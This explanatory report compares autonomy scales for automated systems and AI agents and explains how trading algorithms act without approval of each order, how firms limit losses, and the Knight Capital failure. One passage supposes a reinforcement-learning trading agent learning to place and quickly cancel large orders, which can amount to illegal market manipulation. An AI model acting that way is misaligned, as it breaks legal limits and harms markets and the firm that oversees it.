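# Which autonomous systems run at level 3 or level 4 today, and why level 4 stays narrow

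## What level 3 and level 4 mean

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Robot vacuum cleaners, spam filters, trading algorithms and driverless taxis are all examples. Engineers and regulators use scales of autonomy to rank these systems by how much a person takes part in their decisions. Several scales are in use, and the same number can mean different things on different scales. "Level 4" may mean that nobody checks a system's decisions, that it can stop safely without a driver, or that a user must approve its important actions.

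### The four-step oversight scale

In this report, "level 3" and "level 4" without a further label refer to a four-step scale, ordered by what a person does while the system works. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalog for developers and auditors of AI systems, describes the four steps in detail, adapting them from a 2016 engineering paper.

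At the lowest level, human control, the software only assists. For example, it might suggest a train ticket price, but a person sets it. At the next level, human in the loop, the system does part of the work but cannot complete a task until a person confirms it. At level 3, human on the loop, the system completes tasks by itself under normal conditions, while a person supervises and steps in after errors or unexpected events. The catalog's examples include spam filters and automated credit decisions. At level 4, human out of the loop, the system completes tasks by itself under all conditions, including faults. People decide only whether to use the system and how to set it up, for instance by giving a vehicle its destination. The catalog's examples are high-frequency trading, in which programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, and robot vacuum cleaners. A higher level does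 not necessarily mean a more sophisticated system, since a robot vacuum cleaner ranks above a credit-scoring model.

Securities regulators have taken up a similar scale. In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which advises regulators across the world's major capital markets, published a supervisory toolkit that covers everything from traditional machine learning to AI agents, according to Mondo Visione. *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, a blog post by ipushpull, which sells software to such firms, describes the toolkit's four levels of oversight. The post defines "out of the loop" as the system acting without a person reviewing it in real time.

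This condition is weaker than the catalog's, since it does not require the system to handle every fault alone, and it is more workable. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under a sofa waits for its owner, but few people would call it supervised. Level 4 therefore means that a system acts with no person reviewing its decisions as it makes them. Level 3 means that it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Level 2 means that a person must approve a decision before it takes effect.

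### Levels of driving automation

Cars have their own scale, defined in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which the engineering association SAE International last revised in 2021. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), always written here as "SAE level" to distinguish them from the oversight scale. The level depends on who performs the driving task (steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres) and who acts as the fallback when the system cannot continue. Up to SAE level 2, the driver performs at least part of the task and supervises the rest, while from SAE level 3 upwards the system performs all of it.

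SAE levels 3 and 4 differ in their fallback. At SAE level 3, the fallback is a driver who must be ready to take over. For example, if a system that drives in freeway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues a request to intervene and can keep driving for at least several seconds, during which the driver is expected to take the wheel. At SAE level 4, the system performs the fallback itself. If a driverless car in a city centre develops a serious fault, it switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. SAE calls the result a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A system that can do this only in some circumstances, such as where the road has a free shoulder, is still at SAE level 3. Under the standard, manufacturers may bar people from taking over at SAE level 4 when a takeover would make a crash more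 likely.

The SAE levels match the oversight scale only loosely, although both use the same numbers. A driver at SAE level 3 does not have to supervise the system and only has to respond to a request to intervene. Level 3 of the oversight scale requires a person who watches all the time and can step in, which describes the driver at SAE level 2, where the car steers and brakes under supervision. A car at SAE level 3 falls somewhere between levels 3 and 4 of the oversight scale, because nobody has to review its manoeuvres but a person must still be available. SAE also assigns its levels by each party's intended role rather than their conduct, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

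A system at SAE level 4 drives itself only within its operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks in which its makers intend it to act alone and have permission to let it do so. A robotaxi's domain might be one part of one city, in certain weather. Only SAE level 5 removes this restriction, and it requires a system that can drive on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. An earlier edition of the standard, which Alibaba Cloud hosts on its developer site, explains that a system's role and the conditions under which it performs that role are independent of each other, although the scale combines both into one number. A valet-parking feature and a taxi service that covers a whole district can both be at SAE level 4, so an accurate description gives the domain as well as the level. Outside driving, too, saying that a system "runs at level 4" conveys little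 without saying where it runs and on which tasks.

The 2021 revision distinguished remote assistance from remote driving, a distinction that CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) summarises. A remote assistant tells a stuck vehicle where to go, and the vehicle still does the driving. A remote driver takes over the whole driving task, and SAE does not count this as automated driving, even though nobody sits behind the wheel.

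### The user's role with a software agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, whoever made the request. The user is an operator at L1, a collaborator at L2, a consultant at L3, an approver at L4 and an observer at L5. The paper illustrates the levels with a hypothetical agent that gets the same request at every level: to help the user research how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out.

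At L1 the user plans and carries out the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand. At L2 the user and agent divide the work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks. At L3 the agent does the work and consults the user on direction. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but cannot take control.

An L4 agent displays its plan for information only. The user can list in advance the actions that need approval. Otherwise, the agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs approval for something consequential. For example, it might ask for a database password, and ask the user to confirm the format of the final report before writing it. At L5, the agent resolves obstacles itself and delivers the finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise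 influence the work.

L4 on this scale therefore keeps a person in the loop for selected actions, and those actions run at level 2 on the oversight scale. An L5 agent does not always run at level 4 either. While a user watches its log live, ready to shut it off, the user is on the loop and the agent runs at level 3. If the user goes home for the night, the same agent runs at level 4 with no change to its software.

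### Three systems on the three scales

Three typical systems illustrate the mismatch. The robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, keeps to one part of a city and can call a remote assistant. The market-making algorithm continuously posts prices at which it will buy and sell a security, while a trader monitors it. The coding agent edits and tests software by itself but asks the user before merging its changes into the shared version of the program. SAE's levels apply only to road vehicles, so the SAE entries for the algorithm and the coding agent are analogies, based on who takes over when the system cannot continue. The user-role levels also apply only loosely to systems that are not AI agents.

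| System | Oversight scale | SAE scale | User-role scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Level 4 for each manoeuvre | SAE level 4 | L5 if the passenger is the user; nearer L4 if the remote assistant is |
| Market-making algorithm | Level 4 for each order; level 3 over the trading day | Outside the scale; resembles SAE level 4 if it withdraws its own orders and halts after a fault, SAE level 3 if a trader must take over | Close to L5 if the trader can only watch and switch it off |
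| Coding agent | Level 2 for the merge; level 3 or 4 for the edits before it, depending on whether anyone watches | Outside the scale; resembles SAE level 3, because it relies on the user when it cannot continue | L4 |

All three systems can be labelled "level 4", but for largely different reasons. The algorithm qualifies because nobody approves its orders, while the coding agent qualifies because somebody does approve its merges. The robotaxi qualifies both because no one reviews its manoeuvres and because it can bring itself to a safe stop.

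Level 3 and level 4 have another meaning in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which ranks AI systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and treats autonomy separately. Level 3, "Expert", starts at the 90th percentile of those adults, and level 4, "Exceptional", starts higher. A model could reach level 4 in this sense and still need a person to approve every step it takes.

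### Decision timescale

The market-making algorithm has two entries in the oversight column because its level depends on the decision timescale, the period over which one asks whether a person takes part. For a single order, the algorithm is at level 4 because it computes a price and sends the order before anyone could review it. Over a trading day, it is at level 3 because a trader follows its holdings and its profit or loss and can stop it. Over a year, people choose the markets, rewrite the code and decide whether to keep using the algorithm, so it looks like an ordinary tool under human control. Each answer is correct for its period, and some of the dispute over whether trading is fully autonomous arises because people have different periods in mind.

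SAE makes the same distinction in its definitions for driving. The driving task includes only what happens in real time on the road, so it excludes scheduling the trip and choosing the destination. A passenger who orders a taxi and a fleet operator who authorises the ride both make decisions about the journey, but neither lowers the vehicle's SAE level.

Systems whose decisions people can correct only afterwards are harder to classify. Poretschkin and colleagues classify a fraud detector as on the loop if people can override its decisions afterwards, and as out of the loop otherwise. Read literally, that rule would count an unwatched system as supervised if people could appeal its decisions. This is reasonable where a later correction repairs the damage, as when a bank releases a payment that its software blocked by mistake, but it makes no sense for a collision. A useful test is therefore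 whether a person can act before the harm becomes permanent. People have far more time to correct a misfiled email than to prevent a collision at a junction.

EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists system design, real-time monitoring and audits after the decision as stages where human judgment can enter, and warns that the mere presence of a person does not ensure better outcomes. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) describes real-time supervisory control as often infeasible. It also criticises level scales themselves, because they focus on who decides and who acts, whereas the failures that critics report have mostly arisen earlier, when a person has to make sense of the situation. The criticism is fair, since a trader who watches a screen without understanding what the algorithm is doing still counts as a human on the loop.

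### Autonomy and capability

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user. They argue that developers can set this deliberately, whatever the agent is able to do, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a more capable agent. In their example, the model, tools, computer and request stay the same from L1 to L5, and only the rules for involving the user change. By this definition, a strong agent that has to consult its user before every action has much less autonomy than a program that can only call a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching.

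*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how the field evaluates agents, treats autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which performance tests can in principle measure. On the view of Feng and colleagues, such tests alone cannot determine how autonomous an agent is, because a developer could add or remove an approval step without changing the agent's skill.

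Feng and colleagues define autonomy as separate from capability but grant that capability influences it, and their proposed method for rating agents also depends on capability. In what they call an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success threshold on all of them, it counts as L5. If it falls short, a user begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting, as at L4, then by giving the kind of advice typical of L3, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The result is the smallest amount of human involvement with which the agent succeeds, which depends on how good the agent is and how hard the tasks are. The procedure can show how far an agent could work without its user, but one has to look at the product to learn whether the developer has released it on those terms.

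A second proposal in the same essay fits the idea of a design decision better. An outside body would issue "autonomy certificates", each setting the highest level at which an agent may operate with specified tools in a specified environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. This amounts to an operating domain for software, since the certificate would let the agent act alone only under particular conditions.

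The distinction between autonomy and capability helps explain why level 4 stays narrow. Autonomy is a design decision, so unattended operation doesn't spread by itself as models improve. Somebody has to remove the reviewer and answer for having done so. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore ask developers to justify the level case by case, based on the application, its context and its reliability. A vacuum cleaner with very modest abilities can pass such a test because its mistakes do almost no harm, while a far more capable agent with access to a company's payment system may fail it.

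## How a trading algorithm acts without approval of each order

Decades ago, financial firms stopped having a person review each trading decision. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its price, size or timing. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), the definition excludes software that only forwards orders to an exchange or processes trades afterwards. It is still broad enough to include both a program that spreads a pension fund's purchase over an afternoon and a market maker's program that replaces its quotes many times a second.

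Algorithms account for a large share of trading, although the figure depends on the market and on what is counted. On India's National Stock Exchange, they handled roughly 54% of trades in shares by value at the end of February 2025, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, and they had dominated derivatives trading there for most of a decade. TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026), a summary of the exchange's own report, is more recent but counts only firms that keep their servers inside the exchange's data centre to save time. These firms accounted for a record 43.4% of turnover in shares. Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data* reports that about 63% of hedge funds that answered a 2025 survey relied on algorithms for more than half of their trading. None of these figures measures how closely people watched the algorithms.

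### From market data to an updated position

*AI in Trading* (2026), a paper from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), follows one such system step by step. The FMSB is a private body of firms from wholesale markets. The paper's case study is a hypothetical liquidity provider, or market maker, in spot foreign exchange, where currencies trade at the current price. The firm quotes prices to its own clients and on trading venues.

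The system starts each cycle by taking in market prices, the firm's own positions, and text from news feeds, central banks and analysts. Staff choose these sources and the currencies to trade when they set up the system, and the software then processes whatever arrives.

The system then turns the data into signals, which are numbers that may help predict prices. A large language model condenses the text into measures of market sentiment and the economic outlook. People choose which signals the system uses and test whether they help predict prices, while the software computes each signal's current value.

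Another layer of models uses the signals to forecast prices or client demand. A risk model compares the firm's position with the amount of risk the firm will accept, and a market impact model estimates what a trade would cost. People set that amount of risk and choose and validate the models. However, the models update themselves on live data, so the system may be using parameters that nobody entered or looked at.

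The pricing algorithm then sets a bid, the price at which the firm will buy, and an ask, the price at which it will sell. In the FMSB's example, the algorithm uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward. People define the reward, and the program learns how far to shift the prices as conditions change.

Every trade must first pass gateway control, an independent check between the system and the outside world. Staff set limits on price, order size and position, and software applies them to every order. These controls are separate from the AI components, so a faulty forecast cannot loosen them.

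Orders execute at the trading venue. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes how this works on a stock exchange. The exchange's gateways check each incoming message, a sequencer puts the messages in order, and a matching engine processes them one at a time, pairing buyers with sellers. The order with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the oldest order goes first. The exchange sets these rules in advance, and none of its staff decides on a particular trade.

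The market maker's system then receives a confirmation, updates the firm's position and starts the cycle again without anyone at the firm having to act. If the firm has just sold euros, its next quote for euros will usually be slightly higher because it holds fewer of them.

### A rule for setting quotes

*High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008) derives a very simple rule linking a market maker's quotes to its position in a single stock. According to *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019), this work is the foundation of contemporary market-making models. The rule addresses a basic problem in market making. A market maker earns the spread, the difference between its ask and its bid, but every purchase leaves it with shares whose price may fall.

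The rule starts by computing a reservation price, which is what a share is worth to this particular market maker, given what it already holds:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here r is the reservation price and s is the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best ask in the market. The market maker holds q shares, and q is negative if it has sold shares it does not own. Its aversion to risk is γ (gamma), the volatility of the share price is σ (sigma), and T − t is the time left in the trading session.

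The formula comes from deducting an amount for risk from what the shares are worth to the market maker. If the market maker kept its q shares until the end of the session, the variance of their value would be q²σ²(T − t). Avellaneda and Stoikov assume a form of risk aversion that lowers the worth of the holding by γ/2 times this variance. One more share would then add s − (2q + 1)γσ²(T − t)/2 to that worth, and selling a share would give up s − (2q − 1)γσ²(T − t)/2. The reservation price is the average of these two amounts.

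The market maker then places its bid and its ask at equal distances below and above the reservation price, with this spread between them:

spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

The new symbol, k, describes how quickly the rate of incoming orders falls as a quote moves away from the mid-price. In the model, orders reach a quote at distance δ from the mid-price at a rate of Ae^(−kδ), where A is the rate at the mid-price. A wider spread earns more on each trade but attracts fewer trades. For a market maker with no aversion to risk, the best spread would be 2/k.

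In their simulations, Avellaneda and Stoikov used s = 100 dollars, σ = 2, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5, A = 140 and a session of length T = 1. At the start of the session, γσ²(T − t) is 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.40, and (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k) is 20 × ln(1.0667), or about 1.29. The spread is therefore about $1.69. With the mid-price still at $100, the rule gives these quotes:

| Time left | Shares held | Reservation price | Bid | Ask |
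|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session | 0 | $100.00 | $99.15 | $100.85 |
| Whole session | 2 | $99.20 | $98.35 | $100.05 |
| Whole session | −2 | $100.80 | $99.95 | $101.65 |
| Half the session | 2 | $99.60 | $98.85 | $100.35 |

When the market maker holds two shares, it offers to sell at only 5 cents above the mid-price and to buy at $1.65 below it. At those distances, the model implies a rate of about 131 sales and 12 purchases per session, so the holding is likely to shrink quickly. Halfway through the session, the same two shares shift the reservation price by half as much, because the price has less time left to fall.

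Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this rule over 1,000 simulated sessions with a benchmark that used the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price. The rule earned about 5% less on average ($65.0 against $68.4), with about half the standard deviation ($6.6 against $12.7). When they raised γ from 0.1 to 1, the rule's average profit fell to $31.4 and its standard deviation to $5.0. Choosing γ is a business decision about how much profit to give up for safety. People make it before trading starts, and the software then applies it to every quote.

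As *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* points out, the rule omits features of real markets such as the minimum price step, the priority of older orders, order sizes, and exchange fees and rebates. It also discourages further purchases but never forbids them. *Logarithmic regret in the ergodic Avellaneda-Stoikov market making model* (2024) uses a variant in which the market maker stops posting buy orders when its holding reaches a preset maximum and stops posting sell orders when it reaches a preset minimum.

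Avellaneda and Stoikov also make the simplifying assumption that the market maker can update its quotes continuously and at no cost. This bears on whether a person could approve each order, because on a real exchange anyone can trade against a quote until its cancellation arrives.

### Races measured in microseconds

Suppose the market maker in the example is offering shares at $100.05 when news lifts their value to $100.20. Rivals can make 15 cents a share by buying before the market maker cancels its offer. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Many traders see the public news at once, so the profit goes to whoever acts first.

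Ordinary order-book records omit failed attempts to buy or cancel, which makes these contests hard to study. Aquilina and colleagues therefore used the full message traffic of the London Stock Exchange, which the UK's financial regulator obtained under its legal powers. The data cover the shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages. A clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network time-stamped each message on arrival.

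The study counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded while another failed. At least one of them had to be trying to trade rather than cancel. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the later sender could not have been responding to the earlier message. This window was the exchange's processing time for the earlier message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), plus the fastest reaction observed from any trading firm, 29 microseconds, up to a maximum of 500 microseconds.

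By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100 had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The first successful message beat the first failed one by an average of 79 microseconds and a median of 46, and the most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the losing one because of small random delays in the exchange's gateways. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Attempts to trade won about 90% of races and cancellations won 10%, so a market maker trying to cancel an outdated quote usually lost.

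People react far more slowly. In *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*, healthy volunteers took about 250 milliseconds to respond to a simple visual signal, more than 8,000 times as long as the fastest automated reaction in the London data. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) notes that Francis Galton measured times below 190 milliseconds in young subjects in the 19th century. On an average day, all the races in a FTSE 100 share together lasted 0.043 seconds, about a sixth of the time a volunteer needed to respond to one signal. The volunteers only had to notice a signal, while a trader would also have to judge whether the order was sensible.

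The average race was worth only about £2, slightly more than half of the smallest permitted price step. But Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races were worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. They also calculated that a market design without such races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, since market makers would no longer charge for the risk of holding outdated quotes. One such design would collect orders and match them in frequent batches.

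These estimates come from one exchange in 2015 and depend on how a race is defined. With a window of 3 milliseconds, the share of volume in races rises to 44%. Human reaction times are still much longer than that window, so a market maker that waited for a person to approve each cancellation would lose practically every race. Speed only partly explains why people don't approve each order, because most of the volume traded outside races even under the widest definition. The number of orders also matters.

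### Where AI fits in

A market maker could run the 2008 formula with a handful of inputs and send every order without approval, all without AI. Firms have mostly used AI to improve the inputs. According to the FMSB, the most common applications are small modules that forecast prices, estimate how easily the firm can trade, or predict whether a client will accept a quote. For example, a program that spreads a large order over the day in line with trading volume may use AI to forecast that volume, while conventional code still splits and sends the order. AI also contributes directly to some decisions, such as a router's choice of exchange for each trade.

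Reinforcement learning can give the software more freedom, because people specify a goal and the program learns how to achieve it. Researchers are applying it to market making, as in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The FMSB describes a hypothetical case where two firms trade corporate bonds using learning agents that adjust their own spreads and order sizes. An agent might mistake the effect of its own trades for a market signal and trade even faster. It might also discover that it gets better prices by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, which can be illegal market manipulation even if nobody intended it. The firm would need separate controls to detect forbidden trading patterns, because a limit on order size would not detect them.

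In February 2026, the FMSB wrote that, to its knowledge, firms were not using generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, data or decisions, in direct trading applications. In its foreign-exchange example, a language model only supplies signals because it is too slow to set quotes. In another of its hypothetical cases, a language model searches the firm's emails, call notes and trading records when a client asks for a price. A salesperson may read the result, but in some cases the system passes it directly to the pricing engine, which might widen the spread for a client who has been trading less.

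*Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025), a technical note for the International Monetary Fund, found that asset managers had not yet deployed generative AI at scale in their core functions. It cites a 2024 survey of 150 asset managers in which 40% used AI of some kind to analyse large data sets and 25% used it in investment decisions. IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) describes AI agents, built on language models, that could use outside tools to place trades, but it does not establish that firms use agents in this way. In February 2026, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading, a phrase that can include older forms of machine learning.

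The FMSB's statement rests on discussions with its own members, so it cannot rule out direct trading by language models at other firms, or at any firm since February 2026. The argument from speed applies only to fast trading, because a fund that trades once a day could easily wait for a language model's answer. For such a fund, validation is likely to be the greater obstacle. The FMSB expects firms to show that a model's output is reproducible under equivalent conditions, to monitor its results, and to name a person accountable for the model. Language models often respond differently to the same prompt, which makes reproducibility harder to demonstrate. A few profitable weeks with real money would not meet this standard, because luck could produce the same result.

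### Whether trading is fully autonomous

Poretschkin and colleagues use high-frequency trading as a standard example of a human out of the loop. But the FMSB writes that trading systems with AI components "do not operate with full autonomy". It notes that traders supervise these systems and can intervene, and that EU rules on algorithmic trading require human supervision. It also argues that concerns about AI in markets often assume more autonomy than the systems have in practice.

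Both sides can be right about the facts, because much of their disagreement is about which timescale to use. The FMSB's foreign-exchange case contains no step at which a person approves an individual trade, which fits level 4 for each order, but the supervision it describes fits level 3 over the trading day.

They still differ over what counts as human oversight. The FMSB treats automated controls as part of supervision, alongside the traders who have the final say. But a position limit that someone set last month can block an order today without anyone noticing. The limit is a valuable safeguard, and a person is responsible for it. Because nobody reviews the order, though, it remains at level 4 on the four-step scale whether the limit blocks it or lets it through.

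The FMSB also uses "full autonomy" in a strict sense, to mean AI that operates without human supervision or intervention, and it treats AI inside the control layer as a similar danger. Few systems in any field would meet that description. A robotaxi whose operator can order it to stop would not be fully autonomous in this sense, although no one reviews its manoeuvres. The FMSB's claim is therefore compatible with level 4 for individual orders and is not evidence that people check them. Its members also have an interest in the claim, since the review uses it to argue that existing rules are broadly adequate.

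Daily supervision has a limited effect because a completed trade normally binds the firm. A trader who notices a mistake can only trade out of the resulting position, perhaps at a loss, and the algorithm may have traded many times in the few seconds before anyone notices. During those seconds it is effectively at level 4, even with an attentive trader at the screen. The label "level 3" is accurate for losses that build up slowly enough for someone to see them and react, but for faster losses the firm depends on the limits that its staff set beforehand.

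## How trading losses are limited when an algorithm fails

Trading algorithms sometimes send unwanted orders because of bugs, bad data feeds or inaccurate market models. Since nobody approves each order, firms and exchanges rely on several layers of protection. The firm's own checks come first, then its monitoring staff, and finally the exchange's safeguards.

In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, sets out what firms must have in place. The UK kept it after leaving the EU. The US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), which applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one.

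### Checks before an order leaves the firm

A price collar blocks any order priced outside a set range. If a share trades at $100 and the collar is 5%, the software blocks an order to buy at $110. Collars catch a misplaced decimal point in a price, but if the price is within the range, they don't block an order for a hundred times too many shares or an order that the algorithm repeats a thousand times.

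RTS 6 addresses those errors with limits on size and number. It requires a maximum value and volume for each order, a maximum number of messages to the exchange, and a throttle that counts how often a strategy has executed. When the count reaches a preset number, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Position limits cap the total holding, since many small orders can add up to a dangerous one. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must also limit how many securities the algorithm trades and on how many venues.

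Rule 15c3-5 is less detailed but has the same purpose. Brokers must reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or appear to be duplicates. Each broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

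These checks are possible because an order, unlike most actions an AI agent can take, consists of little more than a price and a quantity.

Under RTS 6, a firm can still submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it. For that order, the system drops from level 4 to level 2 on the oversight scale.

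A limit offers little protection if the firm sets it too high. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings by the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds for their business, exempted certain order types from price checks, or relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them. *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, based on interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021, reports that the pre-trade limits in RTS 6 drew little comment. This may be because firms set the limits so high that they don't interfere with trading, though the study offers this only as speculation. Firms have a reason to set high limits, because a tight limit also blocks legitimate orders, most often in a volatile market when a market maker urgently needs to reduce its position.

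### Alerts and the kill switch

Once orders start to execute, limiting losses depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. RTS 6 requires human monitoring in real time for as long as the firm is sending orders, by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control function. When the FMSB says that trading systems are not fully autonomous, it is referring to this supervision.

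The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event, and the firm must then act "as soon as possible". Rule 15c3-5 sets no deadline for alerts, but it requires surveillance staff to receive reports of executed trades immediately.

A kill switch immediately halts a system or cancels its pending actions. RTS 6 defines it more narrowly, as the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every venue. To use it selectively, the firm must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. The switch cannot undo executed trades. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention a kill switch.

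Practitioners interviewed for *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II* meant very different things by a kill switch. At some firms it was part of the automated trading process, while at others it was a chain of people who would intervene. One interviewee said his firm did not have one because it did not trade on its own account. Participants also doubted the value of real-time monitoring. A surveillance specialist preferred to analyse trades the next day, when he could see how the price had moved afterwards. That makes sense for detecting market manipulation, but it is too late to limit a loss.

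### Safeguards at the exchange

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast, which gives people and algorithms time to submit new orders. It applies to everyone in that market, including firms whose own controls have failed.

The last layer is cancelling erroneous trades. After the crash of May 2010, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers for single stocks and, with FINRA, amended their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Such rules let an exchange cancel a trade whose price was plainly out of line with the market. This is the only layer that reverses a loss rather than limiting it, but firms cannot count on it, because a trade at a nearly normal price will usually stand, however mistaken the algorithm was. Cancelling such a trade would also hurt a counterparty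 who has already resold the shares.

### How much a firm loses before it stops

A simple formula shows what each layer contributes:

loss before the stop = loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

The formula gives the loss if it uses the average loss rate, and an upper bound on the loss if it uses the highest rate the firm's limits allow.

Suppose an algorithm loses $20,000 a second. An alert appears after 5 seconds, a trader takes 30 seconds to decide the problem is real, and the halt takes another 5 seconds. By then the firm has lost $800,000. Cutting the alert time to 1 second would save only $80,000, whereas a limit that halts the algorithm without waiting for the trader would save $600,000.

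Limits on order size and the number of messages reduce the loss rate, alerts shorten the time to detect a failure, and a kill switch shortens the time to stop trading. Automatic limits remove the time spent deciding whether to stop, which is often longer than detecting the failure or stopping trading. A position limit caps the firm's holding however long the failure lasts. The formula leaves out any further loss after trading stops, when the firm has to sell a position it never wanted.

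### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, caused a loss of more than $460 million. The US securities regulator, the SEC, explains how it happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

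The error occurred in Knight's order router, which split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange program that began that day. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and never retested the function. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg.

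When an order with this flag reached the eighth server, the server therefore kept sending small orders to the market without registering that the customer's order was already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

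Nearly every safeguard inside the firm had a gap. Knight's 9.5% price collar did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and the 212 orders were of this kind. A cap on order size would probably not have helped either, since the customer orders were small. The account where the unexplained trades accumulated had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could block orders. Some strategies elsewhere in the firm did shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

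Knight also relied entirely on staff to notice problems in its monitoring tool, which generated no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volumes were high. Even so, senior staff saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened. Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and carrying it out. It had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

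Knight had also received an earlier warning. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

Spread over 45 minutes, a loss of $460 million comes to about $170,000 a second. At that average rate, the formula gives these losses for earlier stops:

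| Trading stops after | Loss at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.85 million |
| 30 seconds | $5.1 million |
| 1 minute | $10.2 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million |

An automatic limit that acted within 5 seconds would have cut the loss by a factor of roughly 540. These estimates are rough because the SEC gives only the total loss, which includes any losses from closing the positions afterwards. The estimated losses for early stops are probably too high, because the rate of loss probably rose as more orders activated the old code, and smaller positions would have moved prices less.

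A second estimate of the loss uses the $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, so they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average and would have reached the limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of these positions. At that rate, it would have lost about $140,000 on $2 million of positions, plus the cost of any orders already on their way to an exchange. The account also held positions from other sources, so a limit this tight might have halted trading on ordinary days. But even a $50 million limit would have taken effect after about 20 seconds and reduced the loss to around $3.5 million.

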